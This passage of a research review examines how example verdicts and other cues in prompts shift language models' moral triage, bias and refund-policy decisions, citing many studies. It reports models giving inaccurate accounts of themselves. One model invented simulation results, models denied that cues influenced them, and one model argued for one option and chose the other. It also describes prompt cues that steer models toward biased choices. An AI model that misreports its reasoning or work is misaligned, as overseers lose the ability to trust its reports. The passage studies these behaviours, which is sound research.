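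The reverse order works the same way. When asked about Footbridge alone, the model approves in 50% of runs. When asked about Switch first, it says "yes" to Switch in 75% of runs. It then approves Footbridge 56% of the time after a "yes" and 32% of the time after a "no", so the overall rate is still 0.75 × 0.56 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.50.

If a model conditions ideally on its earlier answers, answering Footbridge first does not change its average verdict on the second case, because an answer drawn from the model's own probabilities gives it no new information about the world or the text. Within each run, the model still continues as the kind of judge its first answer suggests, so its verdicts in one conversation fit together.

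Under ideal conditioning, the drop in approval of Switch after a "no" on Footbridge, multiplied by the frequency of "no", must equal the rise after a "yes" multiplied by the frequency of "yes". If a model approves of pushing in only 1% of runs, its own "no" can therefore lower approval of Switch by at most about one percentage point. GPT-4o never approved of pushing in Himmelreich's 100 runs, so its own verdict on Footbridge should barely change its approval of Switch. If a researcher wrote "permissible" under Footbridge, the shift could be large because that verdict would be unexpected.

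All this holds only if being asked about Footbridge gives the model no evidence about the judge, which is doubtful because any part of a prompt can be evidence. For example, rule-minded judges may be more common in texts that discuss pushing people off bridges. If the question alone lowered the probability of the outcome-minded judge from 0.5 to 0.3, the average approval of Switch would fall to 0.69 before the model had given any verdict. The facts of the first case could then cause an average order effect, but the model's own answer to it still could not.

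Lanteri and colleagues found that people's approval of Switch fell after they had judged Footbridge for themselves. According to the calculation, a model's approval would not fall in this way after its own sampled verdicts unless the question about Footbridge carried information or the model departed from ideal conditioning.

### Do real models pass the averaging test?

Statisticians call this averaging property the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested it on models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. They gave each model a series of random results, had it continue the series, and checked whether its predictions drifted as it read its own output. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on a Bayesian reference model.

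Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in the language models they tested is not Bayesian. Their simplest data were flips of a coin that lands heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. After 50 flips, most models stayed within the range of the reference model while they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but deviations were frequent when they generated 100 more. With numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about which patients had a symptom and a disease.

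That conclusion is stronger than the question of moral order effects requires. Falck and colleagues point out that a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long series. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step will do so at least once in 63% of 100-step series. Judging two or three moral cases is closer to the short series, where the coin-flip results were mostly fine. But the test used random numbers and simple synthetic data, so even a pass would have been weak evidence about moral judgment. Falck and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on the coin flips because developers had trained them further to follow instructions. If so, assistants may condition on the prompt less accurately than pure text predictors do.

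Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran the test in conditions closer to normal use. They had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all earlier answers in the context. On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The averaging property rules out any such shift, so the early answers violate it. The later stability is necessary for the property but doesn't prove it.

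The drift lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions. Llama got 78% right when asked directly and 50% when Kim and colleagues took its answer from the repeated series. When they first put five independently sampled answers from the same model into the prompt, accuracy returned to 78% and the drift shrank. Further training with a penalty for drift also reduced it. Each series repeated one quiz question rather than presenting two different cases, but the results suggest that departures from ideal conditioning are largest at the start of a series, where an experiment with Footbridge and Switch takes place.

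Newer models can do much better if they work the problem out in writing. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) described to models an invented world with eight classes of protein, giving the prior probability of each class and the exact chance of each experimental result for each class. The models then had to state the probability of each class as results came in. When they had to answer without reasoning first, their probabilities were soon far from the correct ones, although the newer models often picked the right class as the most probable. When allowed to reason first, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 came close to the exact result. In a harder version without an exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported simulation results that it had made up, but when it could run code, it performed as well as an ideal Bayesian agent.

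Filbry and colleagues told the models the possible hypotheses and asked for probabilities, whereas a prompt with Footbridge and a verdict contains nothing about judges, so their experiment does not measure what the conditioning account describes. A model that can apply Bayes' rule on request may not apply it to the examples in its prompt. The poor results without reasoning are closer to the moral case, where a model may also have to give its verdict at once. Those results suggest that the formula is more likely to match the direction of a shift than its size.

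Their review of earlier research mentions two further departures from the ideal. Kossen and colleagues (2024) found that models weigh evidence according to its position in the context, and Chlon and colleagues (2026) found that models are Bayesian only on average over different orders of the same evidence. The order of the examples can therefore matter even when the examples and their verdicts stay the same.

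### Copying words and counting verdicts

A model can also move its verdict toward earlier ones without inferring anything about a judge, most simply by copying them. Language models contain attention heads, components that select information from earlier parts of the text and carry it to the current position. Some of these, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the chance of whatever came next there. If the prompt contains "Verdict: not permissible" and later "Verdict:" again, an induction head makes "not" more likely. Olsson and colleagues described these heads in 2022 as a basis of pattern matching within a prompt.

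*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows how strongly earlier answers can influence models in simple classification tasks with no moral content. Liu prompted six open models (up to 8 billion parameters) with eight descriptions of animals, each followed by "cat" or "dog", and then a description of a dog. When the eight answers included both words, the models preferred "dog" to "cat" in 51% to 86% of tests. When all eight were "cat", this fell to 12% or less. Qwen3-8B was right in 42% of tests when seven of the eight answers were "cat", but in none when all eight were.

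The models seem to compute the right answer in earlier layers and then lose it in later ones. Liu read off provisional answers from the inner layers of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. Around layers 9 to 11, these answers were right almost every time, even after eight examples answered "cat", but by layer 14 none were. In Pythia-1B, another small model, Liu copied the signals of three layers from a run with mixed answers into a run with eight "cat" answers. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.05 to 0.43, almost the same as in the run with mixed answers.

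Liu argues that this contradicts the theory of Xie and colleagues, mainly because of a variant with nonsense answers. When the eight answers came from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on these five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". According to Liu, a Bayesian reasoner should learn nothing from such varied nonsense and go back to sensible answers. But if a text pairs eight animals with nonsense words, the ninth will very likely get one too, so a reasoner who allows for such texts would also expect a nonsense word. Liu concedes a similar point about the eight cats, which are good evidence that the answer is always "cat".

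This reply saves the Bayesian account but makes it harder to test. If any kind of text can count as a concept, almost any behavior will fit some choice of concepts and priors. The account makes predictions only if researchers fix the candidate concepts in advance, as in the example of the two judges. The results also show that eight identical verdicts are a poor test of whether a model has grasped a moral rule, because the rule "always give the same verdict" explains them just as well.

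Changing the question can separate copying from inference. Suppose the prompt asks whether pushing the man is permissible and answers "no", and then asks whether it would be wrong to pull the lever. Under the conditioning account, "yes" should become more likely, rising from 25% to 34% in the example with equally probable judges. A model that copies the word "no" would say "yes" less often.

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues described two further biases, along with a bias toward words that are common in general. Majority bias pulls a model toward the verdict that occurs most often in the examples, and recency bias pulls it toward the verdict that comes last. Developers can partly correct for such biases by estimating how strongly a prompt favors each answer regardless of the question, then adjusting the probabilities. In Liu's experiments, a gap of 40 percentage points remained after this kind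 of correction.

Majority bias is easy to mistake for conditioning because both make approval more likely after three approvals and one refusal. Cases on which all judges agree can distinguish the two. Under conditioning, four examples that condemn obvious murders should not change the verdict on Switch, because every kind of judge would condemn those murders. A mechanism that counts verdicts would still push Switch toward "not permissible".

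Recency bias conflicts with the simple version of the formula, in which the order of exemplars makes no difference. It may not conflict with Bayesian inference in general, because speakers change in real texts, and a reader who allows for this should give the latest verdict more weight. A researcher can measure the bias by presenting the same exemplars in different orders, but the measurement alone doesn't show whether the bias is a flaw.

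### Do the verdicts in the exemplars matter at all?

In 2022, Min and colleagues reported that giving the examples in a prompt random verdicts barely reduced a model's accuracy. This suggested that a model uses examples mainly to recognize the type of task and the answer format, and relies on its training for the rest. In 2023, Wei and colleagues systematically reversed the verdicts, for example by marking every positive review as negative. They found that very large models could learn the reversed rule, while smaller ones mostly kept to the usual meaning of the words.

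The two results are compatible. Random verdicts are right about as often as they are wrong, so they support the normal rule and its reverse roughly equally, and the model's choice between them depends on its prior. Reversed verdicts all support the reverse rule. On the conditioning account, a model that still follows the normal rule after a few reversed examples may have such a strong prior that it needs more of them to switch.

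Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test with eight newer open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, such as judging reviews and detecting hate speech. On a set of film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B judged 90.4% correctly without examples, 92.5% after eight correct examples and 47.4% after eight with reversed verdicts. Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples cannot make models of this size redefine a word. His main evidence is that a measure he calls the semantic override rate was exactly zero, but this measure is always zero because it counts only answers that match both the true verdict and its opposite.

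The other figures look more like a partial shift to the reversed rule. After eight reversed exemplars, Llama's answers matched that rule on 52.6% of the reviews, up from about 10% without exemplars. One reversed exemplar lowered its accuracy on reviews by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. These results are consistent with the first half of an S-shaped curve, but the experiment ended at eight exemplars, so it doesn't show whether the change would level off.

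Other studies suggest that the curve continues. Bigelow and colleagues gave the same Llama model many more examples in a financial news task where they had swapped the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative". As the model learned the new meanings, its answers again followed their formula. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it covers, some with only 1.2 or 1.3 billion parameters, learned tasks from examples with consistently altered verdicts. The claim that only very large models can do this is therefore out of date, although small models may need more examples.

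None of these tasks involves moral judgment, and shifting a model's moral verdicts probably takes less evidence. Hardly anyone calls a glowing review negative, so a model initially gives a reversed rule very low odds. Many people, however, have argued in print that pushing the man in Footbridge is permissible. An example verdict of "permissible" for that case makes an author with this view more likely, without changing what the word means.

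## How far do a few example verdicts move a model's moral choices?

If a model infers from example verdicts what kind of judge wrote the text it is continuing, a few examples should change which people it chooses to save. Blandfort and colleagues tested examples and six other kinds of added text in a task they call moral triage. The prompt offers two options, such as saving five left-handed people or six right-handed people from death, and the model must answer "A" or "B".

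The groups differ in gender, age, wealth, nationality (American or Nigerian) or handedness, and each has one to ten people. The researchers tested all 100 combinations of group sizes eight times each, half of them with the options reversed. Each group was the larger one equally often, so a model that only counts lives would save left-handed people about half of the time. A clearly different rate shows a preference between the groups.

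### A cue for each side

Blandfort and colleagues call the added text an influence or a cue. Their "direction-flipped audit" uses two matching versions of each cue, one for each group, and compares both with the same prompt without a cue.

The single-sentence cues include the persona, the emotional appeal and the survey result described earlier, as well as the user's own preference, a piece of hearsay, and a claim about what a helpful assistant would do. The seventh cue is a set of three exemplars, which are earlier exchanges in the same format as the question. In each, the assistant saves the favored group even though it is smaller. Blandfort and colleagues wrote these answers, but the prompt presents them as the model's own. The model could therefore shift because it stays consistent with those answers or because it infers a rule from them, and this experiment can't separate the two.

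The audit measures how far each cue moves the model's choices, in percentage points and in log-odds. In the paper's worked example, a model saves the young in 60% of runs without a cue. The cue for the young raises this to 80%, a shift of 0.98 in log-odds. The cue for the old raises the rate of saving the old from 40% to 45%, a shift of 0.20. The asymmetry is the difference between the two shifts. A researcher who tested only one cue would conclude that the model was easy or hard to influence, depending on which cue they tested.

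A cue backfires when it moves choices away from the group it favors. GPT-5.2 saved the young in 57% of runs without a cue. This rose to 90% when the user said they preferred to save the young, but also to 70% when the user said they preferred to save the old. The pattern held across ten rewordings of the user's sentence. In 44% of the triage conditions where a model showed no detectable preference without a cue, one version of the cue still moved its choices significantly more than the other.

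### Exemplars compared with the other cues

Blandfort and colleagues ran the audit on five model families (DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B), using triage questions and two existing question sets, BBQ and DailyDilemmas. BBQ tests for social bias. One of its questions describes a grandson and his grandmother trying to book an Uber, then asks which of them was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't say, and the researchers removed the answer "unknown", so the model has to guess. This measures stereotypes rather than moral judgment. DailyDilemmas contains everyday moral choices, such as whether an injured football player should play an important match. Its cues favor a value, such as courage, that the answer options don't name.

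The average shift over all seven cues was 15.0 percentage points on triage, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. As on triage, two runs without a cue differed little, by 1.7 points on BBQ and 2.5 on DailyDilemmas. The table lists the shift for each cue on triage and BBQ.

| Cue | Average shift on triage (points) | Share of significant shifts on triage that backfired | Average shift on BBQ (log-odds) |
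|---|---|---|---|
| Three exemplars | 21.1 | 9% | 1.25 |
| Persona from the group | 18.8 | 5% | 0.26 |
| What a helpful assistant would do | 16.2 | 31% | 1.24 |
| Appeal to the user's feelings | 15.6 | 8% | 1.23 |
| User's stated preference | 15.6 | 10% | 0.71 |
| Survey | 10.7 | 31% | 0.87 |
| Hearsay | 6.7 | 38% | 0.70 |

Exemplars had the largest effect on triage and tied for the largest on BBQ, where none of their significant shifts backfired. Their effect on DailyDilemmas was much smaller. Blandfort and colleagues don't report it separately, but their averages imply an upper limit. The five cues that add one sentence to the question shifted choices by 15.4 points on average, against 12.3 for all seven. If every cue counts equally, the persona and the exemplars averaged only about 4.5 points, so the exemplars alone can't have shifted choices by more than about 9. The same calculation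 for BBQ puts the exemplars between 21 and 27 points.

For four of the single-sentence cues, the researchers also tried irrelevant versions, such as a survey finding that one group listens to more jazz. The relevant versions usually had more than twice the effect. They didn't run this control for the exemplars, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 21 points comes from the verdicts and how much from having three earlier exchanges about the same groups. Reversing which group the exemplars favored also changed the group sizes, because the favored group was always the smaller one.

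### Reasoning makes exemplars stronger

Blandfort and colleagues tested each model family with reasoning off and with a small amount of written reasoning before the answer. Llama has no built-in reasoning, so they told it to think step by step.

Reasoning more than tripled the exemplars' effect on the log-odds, increasing it by 223% on triage and 251% on BBQ. If these percentages apply to the averages over all models, three exemplars shifted the log-odds on triage by about 0.7 without reasoning and 2.3 with it. The probability of a choice that starts at 50% would then rise to 67% without reasoning and 91% with it.

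Reasoning affected most other cues differently. Appeals to feelings, user preferences and personas lost about 65% of their effect on triage and between 5% and 26% on BBQ. Surveys, hearsay and claims about a helpful assistant became weaker on triage but stronger on BBQ. Because reasoning strengthened some cues, it doesn't protect models from influence in general.

The formula for two judges gives one possible reason. Models with reasoning chose the larger group in 97% of triage cases, and models without it in 82%. Suppose a judge who favors left-handed people saves them 90% of the time, whatever the group sizes. For a model that otherwise saves the smaller group in only 3% of cases, each exemplar in which a smaller left-handed group survives multiplies the odds that the verdicts come from this judge by 30, and three exemplars multiply them by 27,000. For a model that saves the smaller group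 in 18% of cases, the factors are 5 and 125. The same examples are therefore much stronger evidence of the biased judge for a model that almost always saves the larger group, because its usual verdicts would rarely match them.

This can't be the whole explanation, since reasoning strengthened the effect of examples just as much on BBQ, where there are no lives to count. Reasoning may also give a model more chance to compare the examples and find what they have in common.

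Examples about gender, nationality or wealth barely changed the choices of GPT-5.2 with reasoning, but examples about handedness moved them by about 25 points in either direction. Qwen with reasoning gave no valid answer 15% of the time after examples that saved the poor and 61% of the time after examples that saved the rich. Blandfort and colleagues calculated the choice rates from valid answers only. If Qwen's missing answers were mostly ones that would have gone against the examples, these rates overstate how much the examples influenced it.

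### What models write about the examples

Blandfort and colleagues quote reasoning traces (the text a model writes while reasoning) in which models treat the examples as clues to a hidden rule. After examples that saved right-handed people, Grok identified the pattern and then looked for a reason why right-handed people might be worth more. DeepSeek concluded from examples about wealth that the task prioritized the rich. In some traces, the model recognized that the examples were biased and followed them anyway.

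These models seem to infer which answer the task expects, rather than that the text comes from a person who values the rich more. Either way they infer a rule from the verdicts, but the two inferences could lead to different behavior outside a test. A model that treats the examples as a puzzle may ignore them when a real user describes an emergency.

The exemplars also fit two rules. In each one, a smaller group of left-handed people survives, so the rule could be "save left-handed people" or "save the smaller group", and the traces show that models sometimes inferred the second. A model following that rule would save the left-handed group only when it was the smaller one, about half the time. The audit would then record little or no shift even though the examples had reversed many of the model's choices, so the 21-point figure could understate the effect of exemplars.

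A rule about group size could also explain an odd result for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. The model saved the rich in 15% of runs without a cue, 48% after examples that saved the rich, and 40% after examples that saved the poor. Both sets of examples moved it toward 50%, as any rule based only on group size would.

How much a reasoning trace explains a model's choice is uncertain. Blandfort and colleagues had another language model classify the traces, then compared the classifications with the choices. When most traces for a comparison included a plan to follow the examples, the shift was large, and when most didn't mention the examples, the median shift was zero. But across all cues, some choices shifted strongly even though the traces never mentioned the cue. DeepSeek also sometimes argued for one option and then picked the other. When the prompt contained no cue, 38 traces contained an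 argument for saving more lives but ended with the choice that saved fewer, and 36 of them came from DeepSeek.

The researchers also asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and whether it had worked. In conditions where the cue had backfired, the models named the cue but denied that it had affected them in 78% of cases. Many of these denials may be accurate, because the figure counts every run in those conditions. If a cue changes the choice in 20 runs out of 100, the model can truthfully say in the other 80 that it made no difference. The models also gave their explanations after choosing, and both ran without reasoning, so the result is a reason for caution about reasoning traces but doesn't show that they are wrong.

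Editing the reasoning trace would be a stronger test. If a researcher replaced "the examples favor the rich" with "the examples favor the smaller group" and the model then followed the new rule, the stated rule would be partly determining its choice.

### Twenty choices by the same person

In triage, all three examples follow one rule that nobody would normally hold, since real people weigh several things at once. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can infer a real person's moral preferences from examples.

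One study used an existing dataset in which 132 people each decided 40 cases. In every case, two patients need the only available kidney, and they differ in age, how much alcohol they drank before their diagnosis, and how many children depend on them. The researchers showed a model 20 of one person's decisions and asked it to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. They compared these predictions with the ones it made without any examples. Random guessing would be right about half of the time.

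The examples hardly changed average accuracy, which fell by 0.2 percentage points across eight models. Four models improved and four got worse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most, from 58% to 64%, and DeepSeek-V3 fell most, from 60% to 54%. When the people could also choose to flip a coin, six of the eight models improved, but the average gain was only 1.3 points.

Two simple programs did much better with the same 20 decisions. Dickerson and colleagues trained both separately for each person. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a few yes-or-no questions, predicted 77% of the remaining choices, and a small neural network predicted 82%.

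Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the models failed to learn from their prompts even the preferences most people share, such as saving the lighter drinker, though open models could learn them through further training. The researchers trained open models on 30 decisions from each person, 3,960 in total, without identifying who had made which decision. The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58% of the people's last ten decisions correctly to 77%, and a decision tree trained on the same pooled data reached 78%. A single rule for everybody therefore predicted people's decisions about as well as a decision tree fitted to each person. The models could have gained almost 20 points from the 20 examples in their prompts just by learning these shared preferences.

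### Showing a value or stating it

A developer who wants a model to favor a certain value can show it examples or tell it which value matters more. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) compared the two methods on 1,730 dilemmas that language models had written. Each dilemma sets truth against loyalty, the individual against the community, the short term against the long term, or justice against mercy. In one, a woman finds out that her brother is cheating on his wife and must decide whether to keep his secret.

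The researchers first recorded which action each of 20 models chose without guidance. They then asked again with a prompt that favored the opposite value, and counted how often the model switched. One version of the prompt stated that this value was more important, and the other gave one, five or ten examples in which the chosen action always followed that value.

Stating the value worked about twice as well as giving examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched in 83% of dilemmas after the statement but in at most 44% after examples. Llama-3-70B switched in 78% and 43%, and GPT-4o in 71% and 40%. After a single example, these three models switched in only 14%, 12% and 20% of dilemmas, respectively. Five examples brought Llama and GPT-4o to about 40%, and ten added almost nothing. Qwen2-72B fell from 28% with five examples to 19% with ten.

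Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to an extra step, since with examples the model must work out which value they share before applying it to a new case. The true gap could be larger because, by their description, the examples always chose the first action or always the second, so a model could have switched by copying the position and ignoring the value.

These results are a baseline from 2024, and Yuan and colleagues tested no models that reason at length before answering. Blandfort and colleagues nevertheless found a similar pattern in newer models on DailyDilemmas, where stated user preferences and emotional appeals were the strongest cues and exemplars had less effect than on triage. On triage, where the options name the groups, exemplars were the strongest cue when models used reasoning.

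### Is a crude rule easier to infer?

A simple explanation for these differences is that three examples are enough when they all follow one crude rule, while a person's mixed preferences are much harder to infer. Across the experiments, examples tend to shift the model's choices less when the rule is harder to find.

| Experiment | Examples | Rule behind the examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blandfort and colleagues, triage | 3 | Save the named group | Choices shift by 21 points |
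| Blandfort and colleagues, DailyDilemmas | 3 | Favor a value that the options don't name | Choices shift by 9 points at most |
| Yuan and colleagues | 5 or 10 | Favor a value across different situations | The three strongest models switch in about 40% of dilemmas |
| Dickerson and colleagues | 20 | Weigh age, drinking and dependents as one person does | Accuracy changes by −0.2 points on average |

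The studies are only loosely comparable because they measure different things. Blandfort and colleagues count any movement toward the examples, whereas Dickerson and colleagues count only correct predictions. GPT-4o's accuracy on the kidney cases fell from 61% to 57% with 20 examples in the prompt, so the examples changed its answers but didn't improve them. The 21-point shift on triage and the lower accuracy on the kidney cases could in principle both happen because the model merely copies surface features of the examples.

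The kidney experiment also used different models, from 2024 and early 2025, most of which answer without reasoning. Reasoning tripled the effect of exemplars on triage, so it might have helped with kidneys too. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 both reason, but Gemini gained most of all the models and DeepSeek-R1 gained only one point.

Some results don't fit the simple version of this explanation. "Loyalty matters more than truth" is as short a rule as "save left-handed people", yet models often missed it. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored crude rules about gender and nationality that other models followed. A better explanation is that examples work when the rule refers to something stated directly in the options. The word "left-handed" appears in every triage example and again in the question, but the model has to recognize loyalty in a story about a cheating husband and again in one about an employer.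 This also explains the kidney cases, where the options state age and drinking but not the trade-off between them.

A new kidney experiment could refute this explanation by taking the 20 decisions from an invented person who always gives the kidney to the younger patient. That rule is simple and easy to spot, so a few examples should be enough for a model to predict the rest. If the model still did no better than without examples, the problem would be the task or the prompt format.

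The opposite test could use the triage task, with exemplars that follow a rule with a trade-off, such as saving the young unless the other group is at least twice as large. If the explanation is right, models should learn the preference for the young but miss the exception, even with enough examples for a decision tree to find it. If they reproduced the exception, trade-offs would not be an obstacle. Both tests would need the same models, with reasoning on and off, because the explanation would also be wrong if a reasoning model matched the decision tree on the original kidney data.

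## Do the facts of a past case push the same way as its verdict?

Every example in the triage and kidney experiments combined facts with a verdict, so either part could have caused the shifts. Yao and colleagues varied the two parts separately, but they had models decide refunds, warranty claims, insurance claims and similar requests under written rules rather than judge moral dilemmas. A rule such as "under two hours of play" also leaves less to judgment than any shared principle about killing does.

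The researchers paraphrased nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, Apple, eBay and the US tax agency, into five or six numbered rules each. The prompt told the model to decide each request by applying these rules to the facts of the request. In most conditions, the prompt also contained three past cases, each with the verdict APPROVE, DENY or no verdict.

### Two sets of facts for one request

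Yao and colleagues wrote six near-copies of each request by changing a few details. Under the rules, three deserved approval and three deserved denial. One example is the Steam customer who had played for three hours and complained about the removed co-op mode.

All three deniable near-copies repeat the complaint about the co-op mode. In one, the customer wants a refund for in-game currency, which the rules exclude. In another, Steam has banned the customer's account from the game. In the last, the customer bought the game 200 days ago and has played for 120 hours. The three approvable near-copies differ from the real request only in playtime, which is between 40 and 90 minutes, under the two-hour limit.

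Switching the verdicts in these past cases from DENY to APPROVE raised DeepSeek's approvals from zero in six tries to six in six. In one approval, the model cited "similar past cases" and argued that losing the co-op mode was a valid reason for a discretionary refund. The three APPROVE verdicts contradicted the written rules, but DeepSeek treated them as guidance.

When the past cases were shown without their verdicts, DeepSeek approved the request in none of six tries, whether the cases were approvable or deniable. It had approved only once in six tries with no past cases, so the rate had almost no room to fall. The effect of the facts can be seen in the average over all 65 requests, but not in this one.

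### Opposite effects

The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates for the public policies. Each rate comes from 390 decisions, six per request. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the time.

| Facts of the three past cases | Marked DENY | No verdict | Marked APPROVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvable | 5.6% | 33.1% | 44.1% |
| Deniable | 28.7% | 59.2% | 73.6% |

The verdict effect, which is the difference between the APPROVE and DENY columns averaged over the two rows, was 41.7 percentage points. Its 95% interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, was 31.3 to 52.0. The facts effect is the difference between the two rows when the cases have no verdicts. Approvable facts lowered approval by 26.2 points compared with deniable facts, with an interval from 12.8 to 40.0. Each effect had the same direction in all nine policies.

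In an ordinary record of past decisions, the verdicts mostly fit the facts, so the relevant comparison is between approvable cases marked APPROVE (44.1%) and deniable cases marked DENY (28.7%), a difference of only 15 points. An experiment that varied whole cases would show this modest shift toward the earlier verdicts but not the two larger effects that produce it.

DENY verdicts also moved approval further than APPROVE verdicts did. Adding DENY to cases without verdicts lowered approval by 27.5 points for approvable facts and 30.5 for deniable facts, while adding APPROVE raised it by 11.0 and 14.4. This resembles the human trolley results, in which a condemned act lowers the rating of an accepted act more than the accepted act raises the rating of the condemned one. The similarity may be superficial, since a model can interpret a case without a verdict in several ways, and such a case may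 not be a neutral baseline.

The conditioning account has trouble explaining the 30.5-point drop. If every judge would deny the three deniable cases, a DENY on them gives no information about which judge is deciding, yet marking deniable cases DENY halved the approval rate. Three human annotators read 20 of the past cases without their verdicts and agreed on the verdict the researchers intended in all 20, so the cases were fairly clear. The account could still explain the drop if some of these cases fall under discretionary rules, or if the model was less sure about them than the annotators were.

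### Other models, and reasoning

Yao and colleagues repeated the full experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They also measured the verdict effect, but not the facts effect, on the policies of six fictional organizations, and added Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 for this test. The models could not have learned these policies in training.

| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
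| Verdict effect, public policies | +41.7 (31.3 to 52.0) | +32.7 (22.2 to 41.9) | not tested |
| Facts effect, public policies | −26.2 (−40.0 to −12.8) | −21.0 (−35.4 to −9.5) | not tested |
| Verdict effect, fictional policies | +53.7 (40.7 to 66.7) | +31.2 (18.4 to 44.6) | +30.9 (16.9 to 45.7) |

The evidence that facts and verdicts push in opposite directions therefore comes from two models. In a separate run on the fictional policies, DeepSeek again showed both effects, whether the past cases came from the user, the assistant or a database lookup.

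Letting DeepSeek reason before deciding on the fictional policies reduced the verdict effect from 55.1 points to 37.5. On the triage task of Blandfort and colleagues, reasoning had instead more than tripled the effect of examples on the log-odds. One difference is that the triage task gave the models no rules, so the examples were the only clue to how they should decide, whereas here a reasoning model could work from the policy. But reasoning also lowered DeepSeek's approval rate without past cases from 54.4% to 25.0%, and Yao and colleagues note that this lower starting point may explain part of the drop in the verdict effect.

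A model might also confuse a past case with the request and decide the wrong one. Yao and colleagues searched the models' stated reasons for details that appeared only in the past cases, and found them in 48 of DeepSeek's 2,340 decisions on the public policies. Excluding those decisions did not change the conclusions. This confusion would also have raised approval after past cases with approvable facts, but approval fell.

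### Past cases close to a different request

All of these past cases were near-copies of the request. In another experiment, prompts also gave DeepSeek the near-copies of a different borderline request, chosen at random from those under the same policy. For example, a Steam customer's request might follow three near-copies of another Steam customer's request.

| | Near-copies of the same request | Near-copies of a different request |
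|---|---|---|
| Verdict effect | +42.7 (31.5 to 53.4) | +9.0 (0.0 to 16.5) |
| Facts effect | −29.0 (−42.8 to −15.2) | −22.3 (−34.8 to −9.3) |

The effect of the past case's verdict shrank to about a fifth of its original size, and its uncertainty interval includes zero. The effect of the case's facts shrank much less, by a small amount that could be due to chance.

This result counts against simple copying as the main source of the verdict effect. The word APPROVE appears three times in both arrangements, so a model that only repeated or counted verdicts would have shifted about as much in either. DeepSeek instead shifted more when the cases resembled the request, as a judge who follows precedent would. However, Yao and colleagues point out that the two sets of cases also differ in their facts and the rules they rely on, so similarity may not be the only cause.

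On the fictional policies, the verdict effect also varied when the past cases were other clear cases under the same policy instead of near-copies. It ranged from 15 to 23 points, depending on how the model received the cases.

When the past cases come from a different request, the combined effect of their facts and verdicts may be that favorable precedents slightly lower approval rates rather than raise them. The published averages imply that approval rates were about 7 points lower after approvable cases correctly marked APPROVE than after deniable cases correctly marked DENY. This difference comes from subtracting averages and has no interval of its own, but it is in the same direction as the 9-point difference, also within chance, found when DeepSeek had decided the earlier cases itself.

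### Requests that were not close calls

The 65 requests were borderline for DeepSeek by design. To test whether verdicts matter elsewhere, Yao and colleagues added 72 other requests, most of which DeepSeek had always approved or always denied. Verdicts on past cases from a different request moved approval of these 72 by 4.0 points (interval 0.3 to 7.8), compared with 11.5 points for the borderline requests in the same test. The 4.0-point effect narrowly missed the significance threshold set in advance (p = 0.0504, with p < 0.05 required).

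The researchers also sorted all 137 requests by how DeepSeek decided them in this test when it saw no past cases. The verdict effect was −0.3 points for the requests it always denied, 9.8 for those it always approved and 13.1 for the rest. Only the last clearly differed from zero. Temkit similarly found that models conform to earlier answers mainly on items they are uncertain about, though the items were code, comments and meals.

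This test used only past cases from a different request, whose verdicts have a small effect even on borderline requests, so it can't show whether near-copies would move a firm decision. Luna's results suggest that they might. The researchers chose the 65 requests because they were close calls for DeepSeek, but without past cases Luna decided 45 of them the same way in all six tries. The verdicts on near-copies still moved Luna's approval of those 45 by 27.2 points, compared with 45.0 on the other 20. However, six identical answers don't prove that a decision is firm, since a model that approves a request 10% of the time will deny it six times in a row about half the time.

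Another experiment used 24 invented requests with a computable answer, for example whether a purchase was more than 14 days old. DeepSeek was right in 79.9% of tries without past cases, 93.8% after three correctly decided cases, and 81.2% after the same cases with reversed verdicts. The gap between correct and reversed verdicts was 12.5 points, but its interval runs from −1.5 to 31.9, so it is unclear whether wrong verdicts matter when the answer can be computed.

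### Does the request lack something, or does the standard rise?

The facts effect comes mostly from the approvable cases. Yao and colleagues found 53.6% approval when the database lookup returned no past cases. Approvable near-copies shown without verdicts lowered approval by 22.3 points, while deniable ones raised it by 6.7 points, an increase that could be chance.

One explanation is that the model infers what the request is missing. A customer who played for three hours stands out as over the limit next to three customers who played for less than two hours. Yao and colleagues call this discriminative inference. It can be a sensible way to read past cases, but the model may give weight to a missing feature even if the rules don't make it decisive.

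The other explanation is that approvable cases raise the standard, so an ordinary request looks weak by comparison, whatever it lacks. Psychologists have studied this kind of contrast for a long time. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, gives a formula for it:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment of an item on a scale from 0 to 1. R is the item's position between the lowest and highest items in view, F is the share of items that rank below it, and w is the weight of R.

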